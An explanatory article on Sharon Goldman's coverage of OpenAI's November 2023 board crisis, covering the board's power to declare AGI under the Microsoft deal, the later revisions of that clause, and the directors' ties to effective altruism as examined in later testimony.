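# Sharon Goldman's reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

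## Sharon Goldman, VentureBeat and the five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason the directors gave in public was a lack of candour, and they gave no example. Over the next five days nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and the board agreed to take him back and give up most of its seats. Few people outside the industry had heard of most of these directors, and even fewer knew that they had the power to dismiss him.

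Sharon Goldman covered AI for VentureBeat, a technology news site, and wrote its column "The AI Beat". About 14 November 2023, a few days before the crisis, she reported that OpenAI's six-member board would alone decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. She also reported OpenAI's denial that any of its directors were effective altruists, followers of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. In December and January she wrote more about the directors' ties to that movement.

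Goldman covered business technology before AI. According to her Fortune biography, she spent more than a decade writing about digital and enterprise technology for Business Insider, Forbes, Deloitte and others. She moved to Fortune in the first half of 2024 and became a co-author of its AI newsletter, Eye on AI. In July 2026, the magazine's website still listed her as an AI reporter.

### OpenAI's structure and its six directors

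OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), apparently an uncredited copy of Goldman's mid-November article, says the nonprofit still "fully controlled" the subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, which could make and distribute profits but had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the layers in between. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest. A cap limited what investors could earn, and the operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investing gave them no say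 in who ran the company, and Microsoft, which had put in billions of dollars, had no seat on the board.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its chairman and president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. The independent directors needed one insider's vote for a majority to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

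Altman had supported the board's power to fire him months earlier. ZDNET's *OpenAI saga shows the race for AI supremacy is no longer just* quoted what he told Bloomberg in June 2023: "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. It took shape in Britain around 2010, and much of its early work was comparing charities. If one charity saves a life for a few thousand pounds and another needs a hundred times as much, an effective altruist gives to the first, even if the second is more appealing.

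Part of the movement turned to AI because of the same arithmetic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably irreversible catastrophe. Suppose a piece of research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and the number is vastly larger if one also counts the future generations that would otherwise never exist. Someone who accepts this reasoning and thinks advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe will put AI safety at or near the top of their priorities.

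The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point, because nobody has a good way to check whether a given grant changes the odds by that much, by a thousandth of that, or in the wrong direction. Critics also have a more practical complaint, which Goldman reported in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. They say the focus on existential risk takes attention away from harms that people can measure now, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary security breaches.

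The movement also had a bad reputation that autumn. Its most famous donor had been Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023. A company had reason to avoid the label regardless of what its directors believed.

### From the firing to the return

The board announced its decision on the afternoon of Friday 17 November. It wrote that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that it no longer had confidence in him. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the passage, along with the less noticed statement that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job at the company. The directors did not say what the lack of candour involved (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023).

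Brockman had not been at the meeting, and he resigned the same day. O'Brien (2023) quoted his message the next morning in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*: "Sam and I ..." Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive.

By Saturday evening the decision looked shaky. Fortune (2023) reported that angry investors were waging a pressure campaign and that Altman might be about to be reinstated. The investors could not vote the directors out, but OpenAI would soon need more of their money. That week, Altman had told the Financial Times that he hoped to raise a lot more from Microsoft because training costs were "just huge".

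On Sunday the directors still refused to reinstate Altman. DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Sutskever had told staff Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, had held the post for two days. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, she had spent that time pushing for Altman and Brockman to return.

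Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2023), announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He also said he was committed to the partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear. Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead new AI* (2023) quotes Altman's reply, "the mission continues". Microsoft was in a strong position because it would keep the partnership if the board won and gain many of OpenAI's staff if they left.

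It also gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together. On Monday 20 November, they threatened in an open letter to leave for the new Microsoft team unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote: "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023) gives about 667 signatures out of some 770 employees, or 87 per cent. The next day, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave at least 725, or 94 per cent.

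Fortune (2023) listed both Sutskever and Murati among the signatories. Sutskever wrote that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the letter as addressed to a board of four, and he was one of them. His change of mind did not formally decide the outcome, because with Altman and Brockman gone, the three independent directors had a majority without him. They could have stayed, but the company would have had almost no employees left.

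The letter is good evidence of the pressure on the board but poor evidence on whether Altman had been candid, since the directors had not published the details and most signatories had no way of knowing what he had told them. Some also had money at stake. Before the firing, OpenAI had been seeking a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion, and staff who held shares stood to gain from it. That doesn't make their loyalty to Altman insincere, but it is another reason not to treat the 94 per cent who signed as evidence that he had been candid.

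Shear, meanwhile, promised an investigation into the firing, which the board had not fully explained, and threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

Late on Tuesday 21 November in California, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. It was already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast, which is why some accounts, including DW's, refer to four days and others to five. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the board, joined by the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists those who lost their seats as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. Altman therefore returned without a board seat, and D'Angelo was the only one of the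 six who remained.

Nadella said he had talked with Altman and Brockman and agreed that they had a key role to play at OpenAI, which ended the plan for a Microsoft team. Shear left after two days, saying he was "deeply pleased by this result". The directors had still not explained in public what Altman had been less than candid about.

### Goldman's articles

Carl Franzen wrote VentureBeat's news report on the firing, and Matt Marshall wrote its "4 key takeaways". Goldman's traceable coverage dates mainly from before and after the five days, so her reporting is not notable for scoops from inside the crisis.

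The timing affects how much weight her articles can bear. She wrote the first one when Altman's position looked secure, and hindsight cannot have shaped her choice of what to report about the board. The columns on effective altruism came a month or more after the firing, when the movement was already a popular explanation for it. In order, the pieces that bear on OpenAI's board and on the movement are these:

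- **About 14 November 2023, VentureBeat.** An article on the board's power to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI. Best of AI's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* is a summary of it. The reprinted text puts OpenAI's developer conference, which took place on 6 November, in "last week", and this fits the date.
- **15 December 2023, VentureBeat.** A report on why AI companies and think tanks fear the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Goldman interviewed Jason Clinton, the security chief of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two authors of a study for the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank.
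- **19 December 2023, VentureBeat.** *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, a column in which Goldman admits to having missed her interviewees' links to the movement four days earlier. The date is from Best of AI's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (2023).
- **Mid-January 2024, VentureBeat.** VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, a follow-up column with the views of AI executives and policy specialists, most of them from outside the movement.
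- **May 2024, Fortune.** An article on OpenAI after Altman's return.
- **26 August 2024, Fortune.** *Exodus at OpenAI*, on a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.
- **26 September 2024, Fortune.** An article with David Meyer on Murati's departure and OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional profit-making company.

The first of these found readers before the crisis. Gizmodo credited VentureBeat with drawing attention to the board's power over AGI, in an article that still put Altman at the head of the six directors. On 12 July 2024, in an article about OpenAI's new five-level scale of progress towards AGI, Fortune (2024) returned to the same provision and to the six people who would once have applied it.

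## The board's power to decide when AGI had been reached

A remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, prompted Goldman's mid-November article. On a panel with Yann LeCun, chief scientist at Meta, Smith had contrasted OpenAI, which a nonprofit owned, with Meta, which "one human being" controlled, and asked which of them people would trust more. Logan Kilpatrick, who handled relations with outside developers at OpenAI, responded in a thread on X that quoted the "Our structure" page of the company's website. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the central sentence, "The board determines when we've attained AGI." OpenAI's licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft applied only to "pre-AGI technology", so they excluded any system that the board decided was AGI.

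OpenAI had published the text in June. Goldman saw that it let six people decide a question of worldwide interest, one worth a great deal of money to Microsoft, and she asked lawyers for their views on it.

Two of them called it "unusual" for a board to decide when AGI had been reached, according to the text that Fanatical Futurist reprinted, but neither thought it improper. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle, since a company may reserve particular decisions for its board and the law expects directors to oversee "mission-critical issues". Suzy Fulton, an outside general counsel for start-ups, explained the arrangement by the directors' duties, since an ordinary board serves investors while OpenAI's directors saw humanity as their beneficiary. Asked whether the design was right, Fulton said, "We may not know the answer until their Board calls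 it."

Goldman also questioned the definition of AGI. "Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" does not specify which work counts, how much better than humans the system must be, or who measures it. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Somebody has to choose which point counts as AGI, and the vaguer the definition, the more that choice depended on the directors' judgement.

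Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the whole discussion. Her organisation had asked the US Federal Trade Commission that March to halt new GPT releases. She thought OpenAI's focus on AGI had led it to neglect the effects of its existing tools, and that arguing over who should sit on the board would "de facto legitimize the claims that AGI is possible".

Casey's more serious worry was Microsoft. When a nonprofit wholly owns a business, there is no minority shareholder to object if the mission costs money. OpenAI had a very large outside investor, and Casey foresaw a "big dispute" if the nonprofit meant what it said. Casey doubted that Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI owed it nothing, because that did not sound "like the way Microsoft would negotiate". GeekWire later reported on a January 2023 memo, part of the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against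 OpenAI, in which Smith projected a $92 billion return for Microsoft on a cumulative investment of $13 billion.

### Gizmodo's version and Goldman's second article

Gizmodo took up the story while Altman still had his job. Its article, *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, takes its title from Altman's phrase for AGI and jokes that OpenAI had given a philosophical question, the nature of intelligence, to a panel drawn mostly from business. It also mocks OpenAI's denial that any director was an effective altruist. The article never mentions Microsoft, so its readers would not have learned that the board's decision had a contractual effect.

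It also argued that OpenAI gained from public belief in imminent AGI and that GPT-type models might be "a dead end". The point about OpenAI's interest still holds, but later results have undercut the technical doubt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that the model scored 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with extra tools. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8 per cent.

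Goldman returned to the clause in a July 2024 Fortune article, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale, running from chatbots (level 1) through problem-solving, agents and invention to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation (level 5). Goldman noticed that the scale did not include the term AGI. Executives put the company at level 1, close to level 2, but it was hard to judge how far that was from AGI without knowing which level counted. She suspected the vagueness was deliberate, because a declaration would work "to OpenAI's advantage" and the company might want to choose when to make it.

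The board's membership had also changed. Its eight members were now Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Larry Summers. Only Altman and D'Angelo had belonged to the board that Goldman wrote about in 2023.

### How the AGI clause worked

The idea dates from Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time, since people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2023 Microsoft was building products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, and it had access to those models until 2030 unless the board decided before then that AGI had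 been reached.

On the published terms, the directors would first have to find that a particular system met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Microsoft would then have no licence to that system, but it would keep its rights to the older, pre-AGI models. The common summary that AGI would cancel all of Microsoft's rights therefore overstates OpenAI's text. In practice, the rights to older models might not have been worth much, because few customers would pay for them if they could buy AGI instead. Microsoft's capped share of OpenAI's profits was separate from the licence.

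A private contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI more specifically. In December 2024, as Willison recounts, The Information reported that this undisclosed 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totalled about $100 billion. Casey had been right to doubt that Microsoft would negotiate carelessly, since the company could lose its licence only once OpenAI had systems capable of earning enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed.

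Goldman could not have known this, but she warned that outsiders could not tell what the definition meant for Microsoft without the full agreement. That warning proved more important than most of the commentary around it. The reports do not give the month of the 2023 agreement, so the profit test may not yet have been in force when she wrote.

### Declaring AGI, dismissing Altman and stopping a project

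Declaring AGI would have changed OpenAI's commercial relationship with Microsoft, but OpenAI could have continued to train and sell the system without Microsoft. This power is easy to confuse with the board's other powers because the article appeared days before the firing.

A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without deciding whether AGI had been reached. The firing did not change Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models under its licence.

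The board's power to stop a project came from the nonprofit's general control of the company, which OpenAI had set out in 2019. OpenAI spelled out this power further in safety guidelines in December 2023, after Altman's return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* explained that under these guidelines the board would oversee the leadership's decisions and could overrule Altman. Gizmodo presented this as the final say over releasing AGI, but the directors could also have used it to stop a model that nobody would call AGI. Someone worried about a dangerous system would want this power much more than the power to declare AGI, which determines who may sell the system.

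### One declaration under three sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI's board declares a system, X, to be AGI on 1 July 2028. X does most paid work better than people do, but it costs so much to run that OpenAI could never make more than $40 billion from it.

Under the terms that OpenAI published in 2023, X meets the definition of AGI, and the board makes the final decision. If the board declares that X is AGI, Microsoft gets no licence to it, although its access to OpenAI's technology would otherwise have lasted another two and a half years. Under the reported profit test, X does not qualify, because $40 billion is well short of $100 billion, and Microsoft keeps its access to X. If engineers then made X cheap enough to earn $150 billion, it would pass both tests and Microsoft would lose that access.

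The companies rewrote these terms on 28 October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reported that the power to declare AGI would move from the board to a panel set up by both companies. Under OpenAI's own wording, however, OpenAI would still make the declaration, and the announcement does not specify who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, so a panel might still have had to decide whether a system could earn $100 billion.

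If the panel rejected OpenAI's declaration that it had reached AGI, nothing would change. If the panel confirmed it, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise have used through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, which it had most reason to fear losing, because those rights now ran through 2032 and covered systems developed after AGI.

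On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the deal again. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. On the announced terms, a board declaration in 2028 that OpenAI had reached AGI would not change Microsoft's position.

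| If the board declares X to be AGI in July 2028 | Published 2023 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | The nonprofit board | An expert panel | Nobody; the contract no longer depends on it |
| Microsoft's licence to X | None | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | None over X | End with AGI | Already ended in 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Details not public | Stop once the panel confirms | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |

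Something close to this example happened on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, who is again OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there", a remark that Constantin (2026) quotes from the Washington Post in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Microsoft might have lost its licence to the model if the board had said the same thing three years earlier.

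The definition of AGI had not become any firmer. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini recalled an earlier definition that covered all economically valuable work, though OpenAI's founding charter covers only "most" of it.

### What the formal power was worth

Goldman was right that the board held formal power. Within days of her article, the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he had no advance notice and never got a clear account of the reasons, The Next Web reported.

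But Goldman could not learn from a web page whether the directors would be able to use their authority against the people they depended on. Their dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed within five days. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the board had apparently lost its seats for trying to do its job, which suggested that "the nonprofit is the subordinate partner".

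That inference is fair for the power to dismiss, but weaker for the power to declare AGI, which no board ever tried to use. Almost the entire staff opposed the directors over Altman's firing, whereas a declaration would have set OpenAI against Microsoft. Employees with shares might have welcomed that, since OpenAI would have been free to sell its best system without sharing it. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing, and a board that cut Microsoft off would have needed to replace both quickly. It is hard to guess how a declaration would have turned out, and the closest thing to evidence is what happened when the two companies bargained over the clause.

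In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld its consent to get the clause removed. So by then Microsoft took the threat seriously, whatever its executives had thought in 2019, and it had enough leverage to negotiate the clause away. The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, which is different from the safeguard for humanity that OpenAI had described in 2023.

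The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer contains the sentence Kilpatrick quoted. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, compared the nonprofit's powers before and after it and listed "Nonprofit governance of AGI when developed" as "Yes" before and "No" after.

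## What the directors' ties to effective altruism do and do not explain

When Goldman asked OpenAI about its directors in mid-November 2023, a spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists." In the fuller answer, which appears in the text that Fanatical Futurist reprinted, the spokesperson acknowledged that the independent directors had dealings with the movement. These concerned AI safety, or allowed a director "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group". Goldman printed this answer just after writing that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had all "been tied to" EA. She added that OpenAI itself had accepted $30 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz along EA lines.

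Gizmodo thought the denial was absurd. Toner had written a post for an EA website in 2020 about staying motivated when the world's problems feel like your own responsibility, and McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, which funds the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goldman wrote in December and again in January that the independent directors "all had EA connections".

The denial and Goldman's sentence can both be true, because "connection" can mean at least four things. A person may call themselves an effective altruist, hold office in an EA organisation, take money from an EA funder, or share the movement's view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

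### Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Summers

Toner had several ties to the movement, but by 2023 she may no longer have called herself an effective altruist. *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview from that December reprinted by Kanebridge News, described her as a formerly active member who had started to distance herself. She told the newspaper that both she and the community had changed a lot since 2014. She had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 she took over the OpenAI board seat of her former manager there, Holden Karnofsky. Her employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had received about $100 million from Open Philanthropy. AI safety was also a large part of her work.

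McCauley's clearest tie to effective altruism was a seat on the board of the movement's central charity. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece from the week of the crisis, listed her on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the movement. It also listed her and Toner on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in the same circles. A director of the Centre for Effective Altruism is hard to describe as "not closely involved", unless the spokesperson meant that she served there as an outsider. How McCauley described herself is less clear, since she said little in public.

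The evidence that D'Angelo had ties to effective altruism (EA) is thin, and Goldman gave none in the November article or in either column. D'Angelo had signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But Altman, the chief executive the board dismissed, had signed it too, so if signing it counts as an EA tie, he also had one. Fortune (2023) wrote on 20 November that "at least two" directors had ties, naming McCauley and Toner, which was a safer claim than Goldman's "all".

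Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, shows how loosely a tie to effective altruism can be defined. *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, a discussion on the movement's forum, originally had a title saying that effective altruists were out, but the poster changed it after learning that Summers liked EA. One participant replied that "EAs are out" was now accurate only for people who explicitly identified with the community, "which seems tribal". Liking a movement is a weaker tie than working for it or taking its money. But anyone who counts D'Angelo because of his opinions should probably count Summers too, in which case the board that took Altman back also had an EA connection.

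### The story Goldman said she had missed

Goldman's December column for VentureBeat was about effective altruism's connections to AI policy rather than to OpenAI's board. A US specialist in AI policy had told her that anyone not looking for EA influence was "missing the story", and she admitted that she had partly missed it the week before, in her 15 December article on why Anthropic and RAND wanted companies to guard model weights against theft. A day after that article, Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape the rules on model weights in the White House's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

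Goldman later searched for links among the people she had interviewed. The RAND report's five authors all had strong connections to the EA community, she wrote, and Open Philanthropy had helped pay for both the report and the RAND centre that Sella Nevo directed. One of the five, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, also belonged to the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, had spoken at an EA-funded conference and ran a book club for "EA-aligned" security specialists. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Goldman also listed CSET's $100 million and noted that Toner worked there.

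Anthropic and RAND were much less independent of each other than they appeared in the first article, whose readers would have taken them for two separate sources of the same warning.

Nevo answered that Goldman shouldn't be surprised. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. He found Politico's tone "conspiratorial". He said his centre had not known about the executive order, and that the White House had obtained voluntary commitments on model weights months before RAND published its report. He acknowledged that the centre's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order.

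Nevo's defence of knowing everyone in the field is reasonable, and it applies to OpenAI's board as well. A company looking in 2021 for a director who understood AI safety would have found many candidates with EA ties, so the ties alone explain little about why such a director later voted a certain way. The defence is less persuasive about money, because having colleagues in a movement is different from depending on its grants.

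Goldman concluded that the beliefs of the people protecting AI systems matter to anyone who wants transparency from technology companies and policymakers, even though there are so few security specialists. The decisions at stake would shape regulation for decades, and her policy specialist thought people in Washington wrongly assumed that AI was free of ideological agendas. Her argument does not depend on RAND being wrong, since one can agree that model weights need protection and still want to know who paid for the report. It is most convincing for grants and board seats, which readers can check, and less so for book clubs and old forum profiles, from which they can only guess at a person's views.

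### Views from outside the movement

For her January column in VentureBeat, Goldman looked for people who belonged to neither EA nor effective accelerationism, the rival camp that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Two of them ran competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, co-founder of Cohere, did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and he distrusted a philosophy that could make amassing a fortune look righteous. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw both "thoughtful attention to responsible use of AI" and "less grounded fear-mongering" in the movement, and he doubted that model weights were the main thing bad actors needed.

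Yet both companies kept their weights secret for ordinary commercial reasons. So a company may take the same precaution because it fears catastrophe or because it wants to protect trade secrets, and an observer who knows only what the company did cannot tell which.

The Washington specialists disagreed about how much influence EA had. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, said neither philosophy was "particularly helpful" but denied that anyone could push an agenda through his institution. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had worked on AI risk long before effective altruists arrived and that nobody had duped them. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, mistook EA for something closer to an ethical-AI organisation. His mistake somewhat supported Goldman's suspicion that many security people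 hadn't noticed EA.

Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, rejected the idea that only cynical business motives drove the push to secure weights. His objection to EA was that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "logically every other kind of ...".

None of them offered evidence about Altman's dismissal. But many people had explained the dismissal with more or less the same objection Bremmer made, applied to three directors instead of a movement.

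### The popular explanation

That explanation has three premises: the directors had ties to EA, people with such ties put preventing an AI catastrophe ahead of everything else, and the directors fired Altman because of that priority.

Vinod Khosla made the argument in The Information during the crisis, blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for endangering the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. The article disclosed that his firm was an investor in OpenAI. The Daily Beast wrote that the dismissal "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of effective altruism, told Semafor that he now questioned the merits of running companies on such a philosophy. He was commenting on governance, though, not on the directors' motives.

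Goldman asserted the first premise for all three independent directors. She came close to the second when she described preventing an AI catastrophe as the movement's "paramount concern", but she never said it of Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo individually. She did not assert the third. She wrote that EA had made headlines in connection with the firing, "as" the independent directors all had EA connections, which gives a reason for the headlines, not for the vote. Still, neither column included anything to correct a reader who already believed in an EA coup, although by then Toner had told The Wall Street Journal that safety was not the reason for the firing.

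The popular account also doesn't easily explain Sutskever's vote. The independent directors needed him as their fourth vote out of six, and Goldman's sentence did not cover him. The Daily Beast tried to explain his vote by his fear of dangerous AI, citing a report that he had burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" system. His fear was real, but that does not show that it decided his vote, a question on which he has since testified.

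### Sutskever's evidence

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, made Altman's firing a large part of his case. On 1 October 2025 his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors, most likely because D'Angelo asked him for screenshots. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

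Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In 2025 Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's balance to change. He confirmed this, and said he had wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures from the board eventually produced that majority. His long wait is hard to reconcile with a sudden panic about a dangerous new system.

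Sutskever doesn't fit easily into an EA bloc. When OpenAI's lawyer took him through the connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to the Amodei family and Anthropic, he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's conduct. Sutskever found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

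Other parts of the deposition support the popular argument. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it, while the others were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it, and the talks ended quickly. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that its collapse could be consistent with the mission. She later told The Wall Street Journal that she was answering a lawyer's "intimidation tactic", and that the nonprofit's mission did not depend on the company's survival. Both episodes suggest that some directors cared less about OpenAI as a business than its staff did. But they came after the vote, and OpenAI's founding documents also put the mission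 before the business.

### Candour, and candour about safety

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that she rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. She said Altman had spent years withholding information and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". One of her examples was that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. This may have been less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI regarded the launch as a minor research preview and, according to The Atlantic, many of its employees didn't notice it.

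Toner's other example is stronger. She said Altman lied to other directors after the October paper to push her off the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which covers the 2026 trial, reports McCauley's account that Altman misrepresented to another director what McCauley intended to do about Toner. McCauley was well placed to know her own intentions. People close to Altman had earlier admitted that he handled the matter clumsily but denied that he tried to manipulate anyone.

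At the trial, Toner again denied that there was a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman rejected the portrayal. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

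The directors complained that they could not believe what Altman told them, which is different from disagreeing with him about safety policy, such as how quickly to release a model. The two are easy to confuse because some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety. Mira Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked if he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A director could think the model safe and still object to such a falsehood, since the review is no safeguard if the chief executive can talk people out of it.

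Sutskever's memo seems to describe the same episode, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because his screenshots came from Murati and he never spoke to the lawyer concerned. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. So the directors may have had good reasons to distrust Altman but done too little to check them.

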